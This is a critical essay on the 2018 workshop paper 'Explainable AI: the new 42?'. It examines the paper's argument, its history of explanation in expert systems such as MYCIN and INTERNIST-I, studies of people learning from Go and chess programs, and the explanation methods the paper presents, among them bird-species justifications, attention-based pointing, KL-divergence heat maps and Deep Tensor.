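# "Explainable AI: the new 42?" (2018) and its companion overview of machine learning trends

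## The 42 paper and its case for explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. In *Explainable AI: the new 42?* (2018, "the 42 paper"), Goebel, Chander and colleagues argued that this is an old task of the field and that the recent success of machine learning has made it urgent again. The paper's eight authors came from universities and research institutes in Canada, Austria, the Netherlands, Germany, France and Britain, and from two companies, Fujitsu and Accenture. The nine-page paper reports no new experiments. It introduced a workshop on explainable AI at CD-MAKE, a conference on machine learning and knowledge extraction held in Hamburg from 27 to 30 August 2018.

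Randy Goebel, the first author, is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, known for theoretical work on abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. His more recent research, according to the University of Alberta's *Randy Goebel, PhD*, is on explainable AI in autonomous driving, legal reasoning and precision health. Andreas Holzinger, the last author, worked in medical informatics at the Medical University of Graz and also had a post at Graz University of Technology. He had been developing human-in-the-loop learning, in which a person steps in while an algorithm is still searching for a solution. He also co-edited the conference volume, which opens with a companion overview of machine learning trends that he wrote with Peter Kieseberg, Edgar Weippl and A Min Tjoa.

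In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A deep neural network is a model made of many layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Most of the successes that the 2018 authors had in mind were in classification, where the network assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a category. An engineer can print out every connection strength, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the network gave a particular photograph its label. People call the network a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow how it gets from one to the other.

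The title is a joke that the authors never explain. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a giant computer works for millions of years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and produces the answer 42. The answer is useless because nobody knows what the question was. The title can be read in at least two ways, though both are guesses. The 42 could be the output of a deep network, which is possibly correct but of little use to a person who cannot see how the network produced it. But the wording makes explainable AI itself the new 42, and with the question mark it could equally be self-mockery about a field presented as the answer to everything.

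### The argument

The argument starts from a captioned photograph in a 2015 review of deep learning by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The photograph shows a dog lying on a floor, half hidden under a bed. Goebel and colleagues give the network's caption as "A dog sitting on a hardwood floor" and point out that the dog is not sitting. They seem to have misquoted the caption. The picture probably comes from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), where the caption describes the dog as standing. The difference doesn't affect their point, since the dog is neither sitting nor standing.

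More importantly, the captioning system came with a partial explanation. Xu and colleagues' network divides a picture into regions and, before it produces each word, gives every region a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The weights can be shown as bright patches over the photograph, marking the regions that counted most for that word, and the researchers used them to study the network's mistakes. A bright patch over the dog shows where the evidence for the verb was, but not why that evidence led to "standing" rather than "lying".

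The popular remedy for such an error is to add carefully labelled photographs of sitting and lying dogs and train the network again. Goebel and colleagues call this naive. The new examples may not correct the error, and somebody has to bear the cost of recreating the model. They do not say why the examples might fail, but one possible reason is that the examples do not address the cause of the error. More photographs of lying dogs may help if the network went wrong because most dogs in its training captions are upright, but they may do nothing if it went wrong because the bed hid the dog's legs. An engineer who cannot tell these causes apart has to guess which photographs to collect.

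A wrong label on a picture of a dog does little harm because anyone can see the mistake, but a physician cannot check a prediction of prostate cancer at a glance, and a false alarm can be disastrous for the patient. "Explainable AI: the new 42?" observes that in medicine and law, people typically want an answer together with the evidence for it, presented so that they can examine it. This seems to me the strongest step in the paper, although it assumes, without testing, that people who get an explanation will be better at catching errors.

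Goebel and colleagues' central demand is therefore that researchers build "more explicit models of what is learned", so that a program can compute an explanation from the model. This raises two questions that AI researchers have faced before: which form of knowledge represents its subject accurately, and which reasoning steps can convey a conclusion to a person in terms of that representation. The expert systems of the 1980s relied on knowledge that specialists had written by hand. A learned system would need comparable knowledge without anyone writing it by hand. In the dog example, an explicit model might include the fact that a lying dog has its belly on the floor, and the program would derive its verb from the parts of the dog it had detected.

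This demand is ambiguous. An explicit model of what a network has learned describes the network, but by its closing pages the 42 paper calls for "problem domain models", which describe the world, such as the known interactions of genes and diseases. An explanation that a program computes from a domain model can be sound biology and still misreport how the network reached its output. The 42 paper does not discuss faithfulness, the researchers' term for the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

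They also want AI to augment human expertise rather than exclude it, and describe it as a co-pilot for human decisions. The abstract turns to games, presumably because an AI makes a poor co-pilot if nobody can learn from its skill.

### AlphaGo and DeepStack

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, plays the board game Go. DeepStack, developed largely at Goebel's own university, plays two-player no-limit poker. Goebel and colleagues write that both can "crush the best humans", yet "neither program has any internal model of its task". They add that people cannot interpret the programs' representations, that no mechanism exists to explain their actions, and that the programs cannot help humans improve.

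The remark about the best humans is fair to AlphaGo, which beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but it overstates DeepStack's result. Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and colleagues tested DeepStack against professionals recruited by the International Federation of Poker (*DeepStack*, 2017). A different program, Libratus from Carnegie Mellon University, defeated four specialists in the two-player game in January 2017.

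In its plain sense, the claim that neither program has an internal model is wrong. AlphaGo looks ahead. One neural network gives each possible move *a* in a position *s* a prior probability *P*, and another estimates who will win from a given position. The program then grows a tree of continuations by simulating a great many lines of play. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

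*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulated lines that have gone through the move, and *N* is the number of those lines. The bonus *u* is larger for moves that look promising and that the search has rarely tried. At the end of a line, the program scores the new position using both the second network and a fast simulated game, then passes the score back up the tree. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. The whole procedure requires a model of the game, which is a way to compute the position that follows from each move.

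Poker players can't see each other's cards, so DeepStack has to search differently. It keeps a probability for every hand it could be holding, given its play so far, and the value the opponent could expect with each possible hand. At each decision, it solves the remaining game again to a limited depth, and a neural network estimates what each hand is worth to each player at that depth.

Perhaps the authors meant that neither program has a model in terms a person would use. That is a better claim, and whether it is true depends on what is inside the networks. The closest evidence comes from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took up to 100,000 positions from human games for each of a wide range of chess concepts, such as whether the player is in check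 or can capture the opposing queen. They tried to predict each concept from the activity in each layer of the network, using a simple linear formula. They succeeded for many concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The relative values they inferred for the pieces were also close to those in beginners' books.

This method finds correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not prove that the network uses the concepts to choose its moves. Most of the patterns they extracted from the later layers also remained unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy. Neither team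 examined AlphaGo or DeepStack, but "defy interpretation" looks about right for the deeper layers of such networks and too strong for the early ones.

### Whether people can learn from the programs

DeepMind released a teaching tool, AlphaGo Teach, eight months before the Hamburg conference. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) reported that the tool covers the 6,000 most popular opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and 75 games that AlphaGo played against people. It shows where human players would move, where AlphaGo would move, and the win rate AlphaGo predicts for each option. The tool's release does not show that players learned from it, and some of the early use may have been rote. In a forum thread, *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, one player relayed an interview from that December in which the Chinese champion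 Ke Jie seemed frustrated that an opponent had memorised AlphaGo's openings.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) later provided large-scale evidence in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysing more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to choose a move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after either choice. The quality of the human move is 100 percent minus the difference between the two estimates. Quality stayed comparatively flat for 66 years and rose markedly after 2016. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. The first new move in a game gained about 1.1 points of quality on average, compared with 0.6 for other moves.

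Memorising cannot explain all of the improvement. It remained when Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40 percent of the human moves. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of openings are historically new by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show by itself that the programs caused the improvement.

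An earlier study comes closer to identifying the cause, and its results are more favourable to the 42 paper. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) applied a similar measure to 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They split the period at March 2016, when players could first study AlphaGo's moves, and October 2017, when they could also use open-source programs such as Leela Zero. These programs display a win probability for every position and the predicted continuation after any move. The gap between human and machine play hardly changed between the two dates. It fell clearly after the second, but only in the first 50 moves. Professionals who were away on military service and had no access to the programs did not improve.

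For the first year and a half, professionals learned very little from watching a superhuman program, which largely fits the argument of "Explainable AI: the new 42?". Seeing the program's evaluations and plans seems to have helped them, and this did not require anyone to build an explicit model of what the network had learned. The dates do not fully establish this explanation, because the open-source programs also let players ask about any position as often as they liked, and that practice might have helped regardless of what the screen displayed.

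Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went further and tried to teach people ideas that only the machine had. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that it considered and rejected, and looked for the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

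*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity along the chosen and the rejected line. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The requirement of teachability alone removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, with scores rising from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept,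 which is the right description for a study with four participants and no control group. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Even so, the flat statement that such systems cannot help humans improve is untenable given this result and the Go studies.

The complaint that the programs have no mechanism to explain their actions has held up much better. AlphaGo Teach and Leela Zero provide numbers and continuations, but the player has to work out the reason for a move. The grandmasters received no verbal explanation either, because Schut and colleagues' method doesn't produce written descriptions of concepts. The researchers tried to write a description of one concept themselves. They say it seems to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive ends, and warn that their account may miss some of its depth. The grandmaster who studied that concept went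 from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

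## Its history of explanation in AI

Goebel and colleagues believe that AI once had the explanatory mechanisms that AlphaGo and DeepStack lack. In their account, the first AI programs could already be explained, as "a natural consequence" of how people designed them, and expert systems could support an explanation function by the 1980s at the latest. Early expert systems relied on handwritten knowledge, could not learn, and handled uncertainty crudely. Probabilistic reasoning later fixed the problem with uncertainty. Neural networks then brought large-scale learning, but people could no longer get explanations from the programs.

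Almost all of this history is in the abstract. The body of "Explainable AI: the new 42?" adds little beyond its two old questions about representation and reasoning. The reference list includes nothing on MYCIN or INTERNIST, the two expert systems named in the abstract, and nothing by Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher credited there (with his name misspelled) for the idea of abduction. Anyone who wants to check the history has to consult the older papers.

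### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which bacteria were causing a severe infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It used if-then rules from medical experts, each with a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conclusion follows when the conditions hold. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity and made every unsettled condition in those rules a new goal. When no rule could settle a goal, the program prompted the physician for the information.

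*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. By question 15, the program has concluded that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (on a standard staining test) and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 in English. Under this rule, given the three findings, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

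When the physician asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up one level and explains that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to work out the organism's identity. HOW moves down. When the physician asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks where the gram stain result came from, it prints "You said so" and the question number.

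These answers come from what Scott and colleagues call the history tree, a record of each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. MYCIN answers a WHY question by moving up the tree and a HOW question by moving down it. It can put any rule into English because the team built all the rules from only 60 basic functions, each with its own template. The explanations report the rules MYCIN actually used, so the design almost guarantees that they are faithful.

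That seems to support the idea of a natural consequence, but the MYCIN team's retrospective chapter, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, gives a more complicated account. Explanation was not a primary focus at first. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help with debugging. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would also be useful to a physician. That version was MYCIN's entire explanation facility when the first journal article appeared in 1973. Randall Davis then built the history tree and the WHY and HOW commands, and Carli Scott spent several years on a component that answered questions after the consultation. A trace was easy to produce because every question had a rule behind it, but turning the trace into useful answers required a separate research project.

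In a later survey by the MYCIN team, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, note that MYCIN nevertheless never entered routine clinical use. They suggest that this was perhaps because it was a stand-alone system whose knowledge took great effort to maintain.

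### What the rules left out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports being surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. Nobody had put the reason into the program, because MYCIN could give correct advice without it.

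MYCIN also had no medical reason to give for the order of its questions. A student might want to know why it considers one kind of meningitis before another, since a good physician often has a reason for such a choice. MYCIN tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which they had been entered. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, another work from the expert-system era, distinguishes explaining what a program is doing from justifying why it is doing it, and holds that a program has to do both. MYCIN explained its actions well but could hardly justify them.

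Better record-keeping would have closed only part of this gap. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Clancey later recalled labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and came to think he should have called it the team's representations of what three doctors knew. This is a problem for the 42 paper's demand for explicit models, because a program can explain a conclusion only as deeply as its model goes, and MYCIN's rules were fairly shallow even though they were about as explicit as a model can be.

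### Abduction

The abstract of the 42 paper traces the explanation function to Peirce. Pople, in *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* (1973), illustrates Peirce's idea of abduction with an example from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. If all people with tuberculosis have bumps, and Mr Jones has bumps, then perhaps Mr Jones has tuberculosis. Deduction would start from the rule and Mr Jones's tuberculosis and conclude that he has bumps. Induction would start from patients who have both and guess the rule. Abduction starts from the rule and the bumps and guesses that he has tuberculosis. The guess is never certain, because something else may have caused the bumps.

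Logicians can define this exactly. Let *F* be a set of facts that the program takes as true, and *H* a set of possible hypotheses that it is allowed to assume. An explanation of an observation *g* is a subset *D* of *H* such that

*F* ∪ *D* ⊨ *g*, and *F* ∪ *D* is consistent.

The first condition requires that the facts and assumptions together entail the observation. The second rules out assumptions that contradict the facts. Without it, such assumptions would count as an explanation of any observation, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

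Suppose that a patient has chills and a pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a case adapted from one of Pople's. *F* contains five rules. A liver abscess causes chills, it causes this pain, and it causes jaundice; influenza causes chills; and a strained muscle causes this pain. *H* contains the abscess, the influenza and the strain. Two explanations have no unnecessary parts:

*D*₁ = {abscess} and *D*₂ = {influenza, strain}.

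Pople's program would favour the abscess. It searches backwards from each symptom for possible causes, and considers a hypothesis only if the searches from at least two symptoms reach it. This is his version of Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simplest hypothesis. The program can then use deduction to find a test. Jaundice follows from *F* and *D*₁ but not from *F* and *D*₂, so the physician checks the patient's skin and eyes. If there is no jaundice, she adds that to *F*, which now contradicts *D*₁ and leaves only *D*₂.

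Real abscesses do not always cause jaundice, so this reasoning is too strict for a hospital. Even without the test, preferring the simpler diagnosis can mislead. If one patient in 10,000 has a liver abscess, one in 20 has influenza and one in 100 has the muscle strain, and the three conditions are independent, then *D*₂ has a probability of 1 in 2,000. That is five times the probability of *D*₁, although *D*₂ needs two hypotheses. Goebel and colleagues presumably have such calculations in mind when they credit probabilistic reasoning with improving on the expert systems. They are right that the earlier methods were primitive. According to Clancey, a certainty factor in MYCIN could mix how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was not to overlook it. Using probability also does not make the result harder to explain here, since a physician can still read *D*₁ and *D*₂ and see why *D*₂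 is more likely.

### A program that explained symptoms but not itself

Abduction explains the patient's symptoms, whereas MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands explain the program's behaviour. The abstract of "Explainable AI: the new 42?" treats these as one tradition, but a program can do one without the other. One example is INTERNIST-I, which Pople developed at the University of Pittsburgh with the physician Jack Myers.

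INTERNIST-I held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, the product of 15 person-years of work. For each finding in a profile, the team rated from 0 to 5 how strongly it should make a physician consider the disease as the explanation. A disease gained 1 to 80 points for each of the patient's findings it could explain. It lost points for expected findings the patient did not have and for findings it left unexplained. The program chose a disease if it led its nearest competitor by 90 points.

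In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Miller and colleagues call its handling of explanation "shallow". Once it had settled on a disease, it attributed every finding in the disease's profile to that disease, and the profiles did not separate causes from effects. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium.

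Miller and colleagues also list INTERNIST's inability to explain its own "thinking" among the faults that made it unfit for clinical use. One of the two systems named in the 42 paper's history therefore could not adequately explain its reasoning, even though its whole purpose was to find explanations for symptoms. That paper's abstract is also wrong to cite INTERNIST as an example of reasoning over a narrow domain, because Pople and Myers wanted from the beginning to cover all of internal medicine.

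### The Alberta account

Goebel's group at the University of Alberta gave a fuller history two years later in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020), which traces Peirce's idea through four projects. The first is Pople's 1973 program. The second is Theorist, a 1980s reasoning system that uses the definition of abduction given above and lets the user supply the facts and possible hypotheses for any subject. The third is Stephen Muggleton's inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for general rules that, together with background knowledge, entail the examples it has seen. In the fourth, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette made it possible to search for such rules with gradients, which are also used to train neural networks.

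Goebel helped build the tradition he recounts. According to Poole's web page about Theorist, Poole developed the system with Goebel and Romas Aleliunas at the University of Waterloo, starting in 1984. Goebel is the corresponding author of the 2020 paper, whose four milestones include Theorist but not MYCIN. This selection makes the history of explanation look more like a history of logic than it was, since MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command.

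The abstract of "Explainable AI: the new 42?" says that abductive reasoning has supported explanation "since at least" the expert systems of the 1980s, but names no earlier work. The longer 2020 paper gives an earlier date, 1973, and Pople mentions a still earlier program that generated every possible hypothesis. The 2020 paper's account of inductive logic programming also shows that systems with readable rules could learn, so the choice was never simply between expert systems that could explain and neural networks that could learn.

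Atakishiyev and colleagues also connect abduction with the philosophy of science. In the 1940s, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event scientifically means deducing it from laws of nature and particular conditions. This has the same form as *F* ∪ *D* ⊨ *g*, except that Hempel and Oppenheim required the explaining statements to be true, whereas an abductive hypothesis only has to be consistent with the facts. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, the strictest kind of explanation is causal and amounts to a recipe for reproducing the result.

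The most useful idea in their chapter is the distinction between explaining a conclusion by its proof and explaining it by its meaning. For example, all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. The first kind of explanation describes how the two premises combine to produce the conclusion, and the second describes what it is to be a man and to be mortal. If a program concluded that Socrates is a duck, a person would reject the answer because of what it means, without checking the proof. Atakishiyev and colleagues think that the first kind suits people who are debugging the system, and they include the heat maps of image classifiers in it. MYCIN's rule traces are also of this kind. Clancey's students wanted to know why tetracycline harms children, and they could not learn this from an account of the program's steps.

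### The Explainability Winter

The 42 paper's history skips straight from probabilistic reasoning to neural networks. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman, Clancey and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, covers the period between them. A second generation of systems followed MYCIN and its contemporaries and tried to repair the faults Clancey had found. William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) justified its recommendations from background knowledge. Its successor, the Explainable Expert System, derived both the expert system and the explanations from one high-level description of the subject. Other researchers adapted explanations to what the user already knew.

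Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the "Explainability Winter". Expert systems fell out of favour, and research on explaining them declined too. The evidence is a yearly count of relevant publications in their review's own bibliography, so it is only a rough guide. Some work continued, including research on explaining the conclusions of probabilistic systems, which suggests that earlier explanation methods did not simply carry over to those systems. If the dates are roughly right, deep learning cannot be the main reason the earlier research declined, because the decline began about twenty years before deep networks became dominant in image classification.

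Deep networks made explanation harder. The first generation of systems could at least translate rules that people had written. Mueller and colleagues expect that researchers working on today's systems may struggle to produce even the kinds of explanation that their predecessors judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

Within a year of the 42 paper, its last author, Holzinger, described the history differently. He and his colleagues still write that explainability is at least as old as AI, but they call it "rather a problem that has been caused by it". They agree that the early systems could trace their reasoning, but they date the growing opacity to the introduction of probabilistic learning, whereas the 42 paper presents probability as an improvement. The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different things, since a person can follow probabilities attached to named diseases, as in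 the abscess example, but not millions of unnamed learned numbers.

The descriptions "natural consequence" and "caused by AI" only partly fit the early systems. MYCIN's trace followed from its design, but INTERNIST-I had no equivalent, and justifying the rules required separate research. AI also did not create the whole difficulty. Clancey's physicians could not always justify the rules they followed, and Holzinger and colleagues concede that human experts often cannot explain their decisions.

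## The explanation methods it presents

About half of "Explainable AI: the new 42?" presents methods that could already produce some kind of explanation in 2018, and its authors had worked on several of them. Zeynep Akata had worked on two that write sentences about pictures, Goebel on heat maps, and Freddy Lécué on explanations built from a domain's concepts. Ajay Chander worked for Fujitsu, which had built a system that links genetic mutations to diseases. The text closely follows the abstracts of the original papers and gives no numbers, so readers need those papers for the results.

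Goebel and colleagues define an explanation as "a filter on facts in a context". They credit the idea to *Evaluating Explanations by Cognitive Value* (Chander and Srinivasan, 2018), a paper from the same conference that judges explanations by their value to a particular person. Its example is a business owner who wants to sell more of a product. Such an owner can use only a few of the facts in a sales model, so "filter" is a reasonable word. But the definition doesn't specify which facts should pass through the filter. They could be about the world, such as the colour of a bird's eye, or about the program, such as which numbers determined its output.

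### Sentences about birds

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence explaining why. For the label "western grebe", it cites the bird's long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye. An ordinary captioning program might mention only a large bird with a white neck and a black back, which would also fit a Laysan albatross.

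The system starts with a classifier that gets 84 percent of species right. A second network receives the classifier's image features and the predicted label, and writes the sentence one word at a time. It learned from an existing collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five human descriptions of each photograph. (The 42 paper wrongly credits Hendricks with producing this collection.) The descriptions record what a bird looks like, not why it belongs to its species, so the researchers had to push the network towards telling details. They trained it to minimise

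*L* − *λ* E[*R*(*w*)], where *R*(*w*) = *p*(*C* | *w*).

The penalty *L* is large when the network gives a low probability to the words people wrote. To compute the reward *R*, a separate program receives only a sentence *w* that the network has just produced. *R* is the probability this program assigns to the correct species *C*. "This is a white bird" gets a low reward because it fits many species. E stands for the average over the sentences the network might produce, and *λ* sets the weight of the reward. After each sentence, training makes that sentence more likely in proportion to its reward.

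Hendricks and colleagues then ranked the 200 species by how closely people's descriptions of them matched each generated sentence. The correct species came 13th on average, compared with 24th when a plain captioning network generated the sentences. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full system ranked best, but its mean rank of 2.78 was only slightly better than 3, the average across all five versions.

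The researchers distinguish "introspection", which describes the network's process, for example by naming an internal filter with a high activation, from "justification", which shows how the visible evidence fits the label. They say they chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. In one test, they gave the second network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a colourful bird, and its sentence mentioned colours that were not in the picture. The sentence therefore depends partly on the label, even when the label is wrong.

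A follow-up system, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a critic that checks whether the picture contains the features mentioned in a sentence. This check could catch the invented colours, but a red eye that is in the picture may still have played no part in the classification.

### Sentences with pointing

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built a system that answers a question about a picture, or names the activity in it, then writes a justification and marks the relevant region. They collected two sets of human explanations to train it. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs, including pairs of similar pictures with different answers to the same question. ACT-X has 54,090 explanations for 18,030 pictures of 397 activities.

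One part of the network predicts the answer. Another part receives the picture, the question and that answer, and weights the cells of a 14-by-14 grid, much as Xu and colleagues' captioning network weights regions. The network points to the cells with the largest weights and generates its sentence from the weighted picture. Its training data didn't include examples of where to point, so it had to learn this from the human-written sentences.

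Human judges compared the system's sentence with a person's for 1,000 correctly answered cases from each collection. They found the system's sentence at least as good in 45.1 percent of cases for questions and 38.2 percent for activities. Without the pointing step, the figures were 40.1 and 21.4 percent.

The pointing results are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues compared the system's pointing weights with regions that people had marked as evidence, and found rank correlations of 0.34 for questions and 0.39 for activities. The answering part's own attention weights reached only 0.22 and 0.01. The researchers count the difference as a success, but it also means that in the activity pictures the explanation pointed roughly where a person would, while the answering part put its weight elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt that the pointing is faithful, although attention weights are an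 imperfect guide to what determined an answer.

The same paper partly tests whether explanations help people catch errors. Participants saw a picture, the correct answer and the system's explanation, and guessed whether the system had answered correctly. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 57.5 to 70 percent for questions and from 51.5 to 80.5 percent for activities. This is a large gain, but participants could spot an error by noticing that the explanation fitted a different answer. A physician given a prediction of prostate cancer can't make this check, because the correct answer isn't available.

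### Heat maps from a divergence

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Babiker and Goebel (2017), in *Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation*, tried to compute one from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution *Q* is from a distribution *P*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) ln [*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)], summed over the classes *c*.

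Suppose there are two classes, dog and cat, and the picture shows a dog, so *P* = (1, 0). If the network's probabilities are *Q* = (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If they are (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.69. The gradient measures how the divergence responds to a small change in each raw class score. For *Q* = (0.8, 0.2), the gradient is *Q* − *P* = (−0.2, 0.2). Babiker and Goebel rescale the gradient to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which gives (−1, 1).

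Their own version applies the divergence to pairs of classes. With *k* for the raw scores, each pair receives

*p*ᵢⱼ = (1 + (*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ)²)⁻¹ / Σᵤ≠ᵥ (1 + (*k*ᵤ − *k*ᵥ)²)⁻¹.

This needs at least three classes. With two, the value is always 1/2, whatever the scores. The last step combines the rescaled gradient *α* with the feature maps *x*, which are grids of activity from a layer that still preserves the layout of the picture:

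*E* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ |*α*ⱼ|.

This formula has a serious problem because it multiplies every feature map by every weight, which makes it equal to (Σ *x*ᵢ)(Σ |*α*ⱼ|). The second factor only brightens or dims the whole map, and the final normalisation removes it. Suppose two feature maps cover the same two regions of a picture, with activity (1, 3) in one map and (1, 0) in the other. Their sum is (2, 3), so the second region is brighter whatever the weights are. If each map had its own weight, say 0.5 and 2, the result would be (2.5, 1.5) and the first region would be brighter. As printed, the method shows where the network is active, and the divergence has no effect on the result. The researchers' code may have differed, although their pseudocode has the same structure.

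Babiker and Goebel offer example pictures as evidence but no scores. They compare two networks and conclude that a more accurate network gives a better visualisation because its bright areas are smaller, though a small bright area can still highlight the wrong part of the picture.

### From a mutation to a disease

The system that comes closest to meeting the demand for model-based explanation is Deep Tensor. Fujitsu (2017) had joined it to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network, with things as nodes and relations as labelled links. Fuji, Morita and colleagues (2019) describe how it works in *Explainable AI Through Combination of Deep Tensor and Knowledge Graph*. Deep Tensor takes a graph as input, converts it into a tensor (an array of numbers with several dimensions), and passes a simplified version to a neural network. Because the conversion is linear, the program can reverse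 it to find the parts of the original graph that contributed most to the result. It then locates those parts in the knowledge graph and searches for a path from them to the result.

For genetics, the developers trained Deep Tensor on 180,000 cases of mutations and diseases and built a knowledge graph of more than ten billion items from 17 million medical papers. In their example, the path runs from a mutation to the gene AGTR1, then to losartan, a drug that targets the gene, and then to tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A user can check the path by reading two papers instead of all 34 on the mutation. The path is useful as a reading list, but it shows only that a drug acting on the gene has some connection with tachycardia, not that the mutation causes it.

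Fuji and colleagues tested the first step on network traffic records containing known intrusions. Deep Tensor's three highest-ranked factors matched the real intrusions 23 to 52 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 28 percent for an existing technique. They left the question of whether medical experts find the paths convincing for future research. In 2021, Fujitsu and Kyoto University announced a system that adds a written explanation to its estimate of whether a mutation causes disease.

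The 42 paper also mentions *Semantic Explanations of Predictions* (Lécué and Wu, 2018), whose method translates representative training cases into the concepts of an ontology (a formal description of a domain). In the method's worked example, the explanation for predicting that a breast cancer patient would survive for at least five years is that the patient belongs to "The Silent Generation".

### Insight, and the levels of explanation

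According to the abstract of the 42 paper, "it is often impossible to get insight into the internal working" of learned models. Most of the methods presented do not try to provide that insight. The bird sentences, the sentences with pointing and the ontology concepts are all post-hoc explanations, which the system produces after making a decision and which need not describe how it reached that decision. Heat maps and the first step of Deep Tensor try to identify which inputs influenced the output, but they do not show what the network did with those inputs.

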